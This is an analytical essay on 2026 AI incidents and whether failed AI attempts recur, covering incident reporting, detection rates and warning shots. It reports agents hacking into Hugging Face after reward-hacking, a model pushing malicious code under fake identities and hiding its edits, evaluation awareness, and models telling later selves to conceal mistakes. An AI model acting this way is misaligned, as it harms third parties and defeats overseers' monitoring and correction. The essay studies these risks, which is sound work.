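Training can also bring a behaviour back. Anthropic deliberately trained a variant of Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged reward hacking, which means collecting the reward in training without doing the task as intended. It then tested this variant on a simplified version of an earlier incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight models in the table did. A new model may therefore repeat its predecessor's behaviour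 if the developer leaves the same flaws in its training.

In an older example, Anthropic found leading models resorting to blackmail and corporate espionage in invented scenarios. The company now says that training has completely removed this behaviour from newer models. But a later post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes other failures by AI agents, such as altering records and hiding a change to code. The original behaviour may have gone while the broader tendency to act against instructions remains. Magee's case is similar, because his second plot counts as a renewal of his first only if the first is described broadly.

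Test results can also mislead when models recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic left the full results of the blackmail tests out of its 2025 system card for Haiku 4.5, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes, because the model had so often recognised them as tests. Recognition in those tests could make a model look safer than it is. In the newer hacking exercise it seems to have the opposite effect, since every run with a severely harmful act included reasoning that treated the situation as in some way fake.

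Models' internal recognition of tests is influencing their choices more often. It shaped an important choice in 32% of audit transcripts for Opus 5 and 43% for the more recent Mythos 5.2, according to system card figures cited by the blogger cheema in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). Cheema complains that the card barely estimates how this changes the model's behaviour. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of their training or because they recognise the tests.

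It is easier to show that misbehaviour recurs across developers. OpenAI's model overstepped in one of AISI's runs, and Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated AISI's exercise in simulation and found similar problems in models from several developers (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Misbehaviour has therefore already recurred in the same setting, at least in difficult hacking exercises with few restrictions.

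### Whether these were attempts at all

One could reasonably object that a model that works around a restriction to finish a task isn't attempting anything like a coup. Anthropic calls most of the behaviour in its October report "persistence". In its own four incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no effort to evade oversight, and the early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up.

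The objection is right about motive, which is a good reason not to apply the human rates of repeat attempts to AI. Those rates describe people who wanted an outcome badly enough to risk prison or death. But the difference in motive is no reason to expect AI systems to repeat their misbehavior less often. Industrial accidents recur even though nobody intends them, and a model that harms people while pursuing a task will probably do it again when it gets a similar task.

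The most serious case at AISI was also an attempt in the ordinary sense, because the agent took steps towards an aim and failed. The agent, which was running Mythos 5 and aimed only to solve the exercise, tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code.

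### Telling an error from a habit or a plan

An error depends on a false belief, so it should stop when someone corrects the belief. A habit continues after the correction or soon returns, and it appears in other kinds of task. A plan serves an aim of the model's own, so it should continue after the assigned task ends and adapt to whoever is watching.

A model's own explanation isn't enough to decide between them. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the internet was a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that judgment and said it should not have relied solely on the model's stated beliefs. For a similar reason, Powell and Thyne did not judge coups by their leaders' stated aims.

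When Anthropic replayed the incidents unaltered, Opus 4.7 went on to engage with the real company's system 69% of the time. Adding evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but a notice that access was not permitted cut the figure to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. This looks mostly like an error about permission, though a careless one, since doubts about authorisation appeared in the model's reasoning in only 1.5% of replays.

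Mythos 5 looks more like a case of habit. In replays from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the malicious software, new evidence raised the share in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. Only an explicit statement that it had reached the public internet stopped it from using its original route. Järviniemi and colleagues likewise found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

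The replays also suggest something like state dependence within a single run. A reminder of the permitted scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays if it came right before the next action, but in only 40% if the model took three turns in between. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent actions make it more likely to continue. The reminder may also have less effect when it is further back, and separating the two explanations would require replays in which the turns in between are harmless.

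There is much less evidence of a plan. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when Anthropic described the question as private and in 13% otherwise, which is a weak sign that it adjusts its answers to its audience. The agent at AISI disguised what it had done, but it did so as part of the assigned exercise. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards overstepping, but in some runs the agent overstepped even when it had the instructions it needed to solve the exercise properly.

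A better test would be to give the agent the answer partway through, or call off the exercise, and see what it does. If it stopped pressing the maintainer, that would be consistent with an error or a habit tied to the task. If it continued, and other copies did the same without having seen the first agent's messages, persistence with the exercise could not explain the behavior.

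## What should a botched AI attempt, or the absence of one, lead us to expect?

On 12 May 2026 an AI agent in a training run at OpenAI left a note in an internal store of software packages, asking other agents for a missing file. Agents then turned the store into a message board, which nobody at OpenAI had intended. Two months later, agents sharing discoveries this way were running their own code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, the AI platform. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot" for the company and for the world.

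The incident itself included a small example of a renewed attempt. In early July the agents' activity knocked the package store out of service. OpenAI's security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the store, which wiped the agents' message board, and the company resumed its tests. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents had a new message board on 8 July, the same day the store was rebuilt. Two days later an agent found the credentials that led into Hugging Face.

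So the interruption gained OpenAI almost no time. But the leaders handling the outage didn't know the board existed, although another team had seen agents using it in late May. The episode is therefore a poor guide to what happens when a developer understands what it has caught.

### Whether clumsy attempts will come first

An older argument in AI safety is that there will be no useful warning. A weak system can't do enough damage to frighten people, a strong one will succeed if it tries to take over, and few systems will fall in between. Those that do will probably realise it and wait until they are stronger.

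People who expect clumsy attempts doubt that an AI system would wait until it was likely to succeed. Developers retrain and replace models often, so a model with aims of its own might lose them by waiting, and an attempt now could be its best chance even if it would probably fail. Models' abilities are also uneven, so a model that is excellent at hacking might misjudge something else that a takeover requires and fail visibly. Slow progress in AI would leave more time for such failures. If this is right, it makes sense to decide in advance how to investigate and respond to them, because people reason badly in a panic.

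Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that warning shots may come but will help only people who have prepared for them. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, wouldn't make a mistake that people could recover from. Any warning would have to come from a much weaker system, so people could easily draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, for example, AI companies might say that the world urgently needed better AI for pandemic defence. They also don't expect the danger to grow in visible steps, because they think an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence won't destroy a tenth of the planet.

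The Hugging Face incident fits the argument about uneven abilities. The agents found and combined previously unknown security flaws, but most of the agents had already got the answer to their test task by cheating. They kept going because they believed the grader also checked their method. It didn't, so the attack gained them nothing. The incident is weak evidence about whether a system that wanted power would wait, because OpenAI traces the attack mainly to cheating on tests.

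Developers can correct only the misbehaviour they find. If some systems act rashly and others patiently, each round of retraining removes more of the rash behaviour. The number of incidents would then fall even if patient systems remained.

### Whether people act on warnings

Some campaigners for AI safety think it is a mistake to hope for a warning shot, partly because that means hoping for people to get hurt and partly because the cause of a disaster may not be obvious. Suppose an AI system in charge of intensive-care machines killed several thousand patients. Hospitals would report the deaths separately, with one blaming a power cut and another a faulty update. By the time investigators found the real cause, many people would have settled on another explanation or lost interest. A near miss is even easier to dismiss, because nothing terrible happened. The campaigners conclude that the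 public has to understand the danger beforehand, which takes the same slow persuasion whether or not a warning ever comes.

Past disasters give this view some support. The table shows how far several well-known warnings led to international agreements.

| Warning | International result | Conditions at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island nuclear accident, 1979 | No treaty | Little harm, and none outside the United States |
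| Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | A UN body had prepared the ground, and industry had substitutes to sell |
| Chernobyl nuclear disaster, 1986 | Two binding conventions within five months | Fallout crossed borders, and both Cold War blocs belonged to the UN's nuclear agency |
| Fukushima nuclear disaster, 2011 | Non-binding action plan | Same severity rating as Chernobyl |
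| COVID-19, from 2020 | Pandemic treaty in 2025, without the United States | Disputed origin and rivalry between major powers |

Agreement came fastest where the cause was clear, the harm crossed borders, and a trusted institution or a workable remedy already existed. AI has no body like the UN's nuclear agency, and the cause of an AI incident can be hard to establish. But a warning can have delayed effects. After Three Mile Island, the American nuclear industry created an organisation to inspect its members' plants, which became the model for a worldwide organisation after Chernobyl.

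These cases are famous, though, and famous cases make people seem to heed warnings less often than they do, much as they made failed plots seem to lead to success. When people heed a warning, there is usually no disaster to make it famous. Suppose people heed 60 of 100 warnings, and disaster follows 5% of the heeded warnings and 30% of the ignored ones. That makes 3 disasters after heeded warnings and 12 after ignored ones. Someone who looks only at the 15 disasters will find that 80% of them followed an ignored warning, even though people heeded most of the warnings.

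Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on the example of COVID-19, which did not lead to a ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though a laboratory leak was a possible cause. They also describe warnings that people did heed. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA identified the probable causes and went on to land on the Moon in six of seven attempts. American investigators study every air crash in such detail that fatal accidents stay below one per 20 million flight hours. Counting heeded warnings wouldn't refute Yudkowsky and Soares's explanation for the difference, which is that engineers understand rockets and aircraft well enough to learn from a failure, whereas nobody can trace an AI's misbehaviour to its source.

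OpenAI's investigation got further than expected, finding that agents increasingly probed the limits of their environment during one training run and that the training then reinforced this. But the explanations for the agents' behavior still conflict. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a study of 18 AI incidents, notes that Hugging Face thinks the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, while the evaluation group METR found that they most often joined in out of curiosity about the grader.

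The essay *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, from August 2026, argues that people ignored nearly all the earlier signs. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its model to automate 80–90% of the work in several operations, and Congress responded with one low-key hearing. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model had escaped its test environment, but the details were deep in a 244-page document. The essay suggests that the July incident got more attention partly because OpenAI itself stressed that it mattered.

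That is plausible, but the essay looks back from an incident that everybody noticed and picks out earlier ones that resemble it. To say how often people ignore such signs, someone would have to list all the alarming AI reports from that period, including any that led a company to quietly fix something.

Members of Congress did respond to the July warning. Within two days of OpenAI's disclosure, House members unveiled a bill to let the government shut down risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, founded a caucus on AI safety in November and cited the breach. Talks on a Senate bill, however, owed more to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher than to the breach, according to sources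 cited in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse). Bills and caucuses are also a weak response, because they may never change what a developer has to do.

People who took the incident seriously drew conflicting lessons from it. Soares told reporters that the world should stop making models smarter (ABC News 2026, *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*). The security expert Bruce Schneier concluded that attempts at control are futile and that policy should turn to defence (Schneier 2026, *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*). The legal scholar Kate Klonick blamed self-serving hype for steering regulators towards the wrong fixes (Klonick 2026, *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*). Yudkowsky and Soares had predicted roughly this response, saying that even a clear incident would leave people arguing about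 what it meant.

### Why a believed warning might not slow the race

A game-theory paper on the race to build human-level AI, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), argues that a warning may change little even if every developer believes it. In simplified form, let D be the harm from a disaster, which would hurt the leader and the follower equally, and let q be its probability. If leading is otherwise worth A and following is worth B, then

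value of leading − value of following = (A − qD) − (B − qD) = A − B.

D cancels out, so a warning that makes everyone think a disaster would be worse doesn't change the incentive to lead. But if each company thinks its own system is safer, it puts the chance of disaster at q₁ if it leads and at a higher q₂ if its rival does. The advantage of leading is then A − B + (q₂ − q₁)D, which grows with D, so a frightening incident would speed up the race.

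OpenAI's behaviour doesn't fit the simplest version of this. After the incident it paused some training of models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold, at what it called significant cost. But a pause of a few months may not change the race for long. The paper predicts a lasting effect only if a warning leads to something that changes the payoffs, such as legal liability. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed making developers and operators criminally and civilly liable for hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

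### How fast the odds can change

AI systems improve much faster than human plotters. In the famous cases where people failed and later succeeded, at least five years passed between the failure and the success. OpenAI's agents went from asking for a missing file to gaining administrator-level access at Hugging Face in 61 days, partly by pooling discoveries. More capable models also arrive every few months.

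The chance of success may therefore rise between one attempt and the next. Suppose an attempt by today's models has a 1% chance of success, and this chance doubles every four months. An attempt would have an 8% chance in a year and a 64% chance in two years. After a failed coup, the risk of another attempt tends to fall with time, so a long quiet period is usually reassuring. With AI, a longer gap could also mean that the next attempt comes from a much more capable system.

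If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and half of all failures lead to another attempt, the chance of ever succeeding is about 2%. If the chance of success starts at 1% and doubles with each attempt, the chance of ever succeeding is about 6%.

The doubling is invented, and the true rate could be faster, slower or negative. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that AI could take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months. He was forecasting rapid growth in ability, but the chance of success also depends on the defences. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its public product could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test more than a hundredfold. It also calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than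 a day before the breach. Because both models and safeguards change, a failure by last year's model is weak evidence either way about the next attempt.

### What silence means

Suppose one AI run in 100,000 contains a serious attempt at something harmful, and developers detect and report a tenth of these attempts. There would then be one report per million runs on average. The chance that a million runs pass without any report is

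(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37%.

Those million runs would contain about ten serious attempts on average. Even with no reports, the expected number of unreported attempts would still be nine.

The absence of reported attempts is still some evidence of safety. Suppose someone initially thinks it equally likely that serious attempts occur at this rate and that they never occur. The table shows how likely they should consider each possibility after a million runs without a report.

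| Share of attempts detected and reported | Chance of silence if attempts occur at this rate | Probability that attempts are occurring, after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 48% |
| 10% | 37% | 27% |
| 50% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

A million runs without a reported attempt would be almost conclusive if detection is good, but would hardly change the answer if it is poor. If a tenth of attempts are detected, the chance of seeing no reports falls to 5% only after about three million runs.

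The real share is unknown, but Lemieux and Abouzeid collected several signs that it is low. OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of samples in the training runs behind two of its disclosed cases. In one of these, models wrote instructions telling their later selves to conceal mistakes, and a monitor caught it six weeks late. The earliest known activity of this kind was from May 2026 until outside researchers at the laboratory Transluce used public records to trace it back to March, and possibly to November 2025.

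The calculation also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of being detected. Suppose instead that a monitor always catches crude attempts, never catches careful ones, and a tenth of attempts are crude. The average detection rate is still 10%, but we could learn nothing about the careful attempts from a lack of detections, however long it lasted. The problem would be worse with a system that acted only when it expected to escape notice.

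The absence of botched AI attempts isn't necessarily a bad sign. Someone who expects dangerous systems to hide until they can win will predict no botched attempts, but so will someone who thinks models have no such aims. If both predict this with equal confidence, seeing no attempts shouldn't move anyone towards either view.

### Which human failures to compare with

Among humans, the share of failures followed by a new attempt ranges from a few per cent for convicted terrorists to at least 59% for coups, depending on who has to try again. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the terrorists' renewal rate barely raises the chance of eventual success, whereas a rate of 79%, which is plausible for coups, raises it to 20%. Whether AI is compared to convicted terrorists or to coups therefore matters more than small corrections to either rate.

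Same-setting rates, like those behind the coup trap, are preferable partly because they don't depend on what the attackers want. Lemieux and Abouzeid tested 11 families of criminological theory against the AI incidents of 2026. Theories about opportunity fitted well, while theories that depend on human emotions or social ties mostly didn't. In routine activity theory, for example, a crime happens when a likely offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is present. The theory takes the supply of offenders for granted. At OpenAI, the targets included leaked credentials, no monitor was reading the agents' reasoning, and the agents could reach the internet through the package store. Hugging Face's security software detected the attack but failed to alert the staff on call.

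Conditions like these can outlast any one model. When OpenAI wiped the message board, it left the difficult tasks and the agents' writable storage in place, and a new board appeared. Rates of repeat attempts by the same actor would be misleading here, because the next AI incident may come from a copy with no connection to the first.

But a developer can change an AI system's setting far faster than anyone can change a country. OpenAI redesigned its test environments within weeks. A rate measured before such a change may be useless for estimating the risk afterward.

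AI developers also carry out enormous numbers of runs, whereas coup attempts are rare enough in most countries that a second one within five years is informative. If the setting is "any AI agent anywhere", another incident will nearly always follow, and the renewal rate will be close to 100% whether the agents are becoming safer or more dangerous. The setting therefore has to be narrow, such as hacking tests with internet access, and the follow-up has to be measured in runs instead of years.

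Same-group rates would be more relevant to a system that pursued a lasting aim of its own and could pass its plans to other copies, as the IRA's leaders could pass on theirs after Magee's arrest. There is little evidence of such a system so far. Same-setting rates are the better comparison for the incidents of 2026, because developers might have left in place the conditions that led to them. But nothing justifies using the 59% or the 79% as an estimate for AI.

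### What it would take to measure the rate directly

Lemieux and Abouzeid say that their 18 incidents can't show how common such behaviour is. The incidents are known only because somebody noticed and chose to disclose them, and the collection includes no cases in which an agent in a similar position behaved well. The only report in which they found a count of all the runs was the British AI Security Institute's, which recorded ten bad runs out of 122. Anthropic's search of 141,000 test transcripts also provides a total, for one company.

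An estimate needs a fixed definition of an incident. In October 2026 three American agencies defined a "control incident" as significant uninstructed actions by an AI agent that compromise the limits or oversight its operator had put in place. Such an incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The agencies also defined a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

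*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses a different definition, which covers events that caused real-world harm or could have caused it. An event can meet one definition and not the other. In one of Anthropic's cases, a model that was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form found the real website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there. Hoefer thinks this looks like a control incident. It meets the paper's definition only if the applications could have harmed someone.

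With a definition settled, the calculation is simple:

attempts per run = reported attempts / (number of runs × share of attempts detected and reported).

If developers reported six attempts in two million runs, and 30% of attempts came to light, there would have been about 20 attempts, or one in 100,000 runs. Developers know how many runs they carry out. They could estimate the share of attempts they detect by planting known examples among their transcripts and counting how many the monitors catch, although real attempts may be harder to spot than planted ones.

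To measure renewal as well, each report would also need to include:

- the exact model, and whether the agent had seen messages or files left by earlier agents;
- the task, the tools and the safeguards in place;
- separate dates for the event, its detection and its disclosure;
- what the developer changed afterwards, and how many similar runs followed with the old model and with its successors.

The last item matters most, because without it we couldn't tell whether a year with no repeat meant that the fix worked or that nobody ran the test again. Researchers would also need reports of attempts that safeguards stopped, just as coup researchers would like to know about plots that never became coup attempts.

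Current rules don't require all this. California gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But Lemieux and Abouzeid think nearly all of their incidents fall outside the law's narrow definitions. In their October guidance, the American agencies ask for detailed logs and analysis of causes, but compliance is voluntary.

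Hoefer points out that a candid report is also useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor who wants to know what a company knew and when. This conflicts with the game-theory argument for liability. Making developers pay for their models' attacks would give them a reason to slow down, but it could also make them less willing to look for failures and report them. Fewer incidents would then be reported, and outsiders could easily mistake the drop for an improvement in safety.
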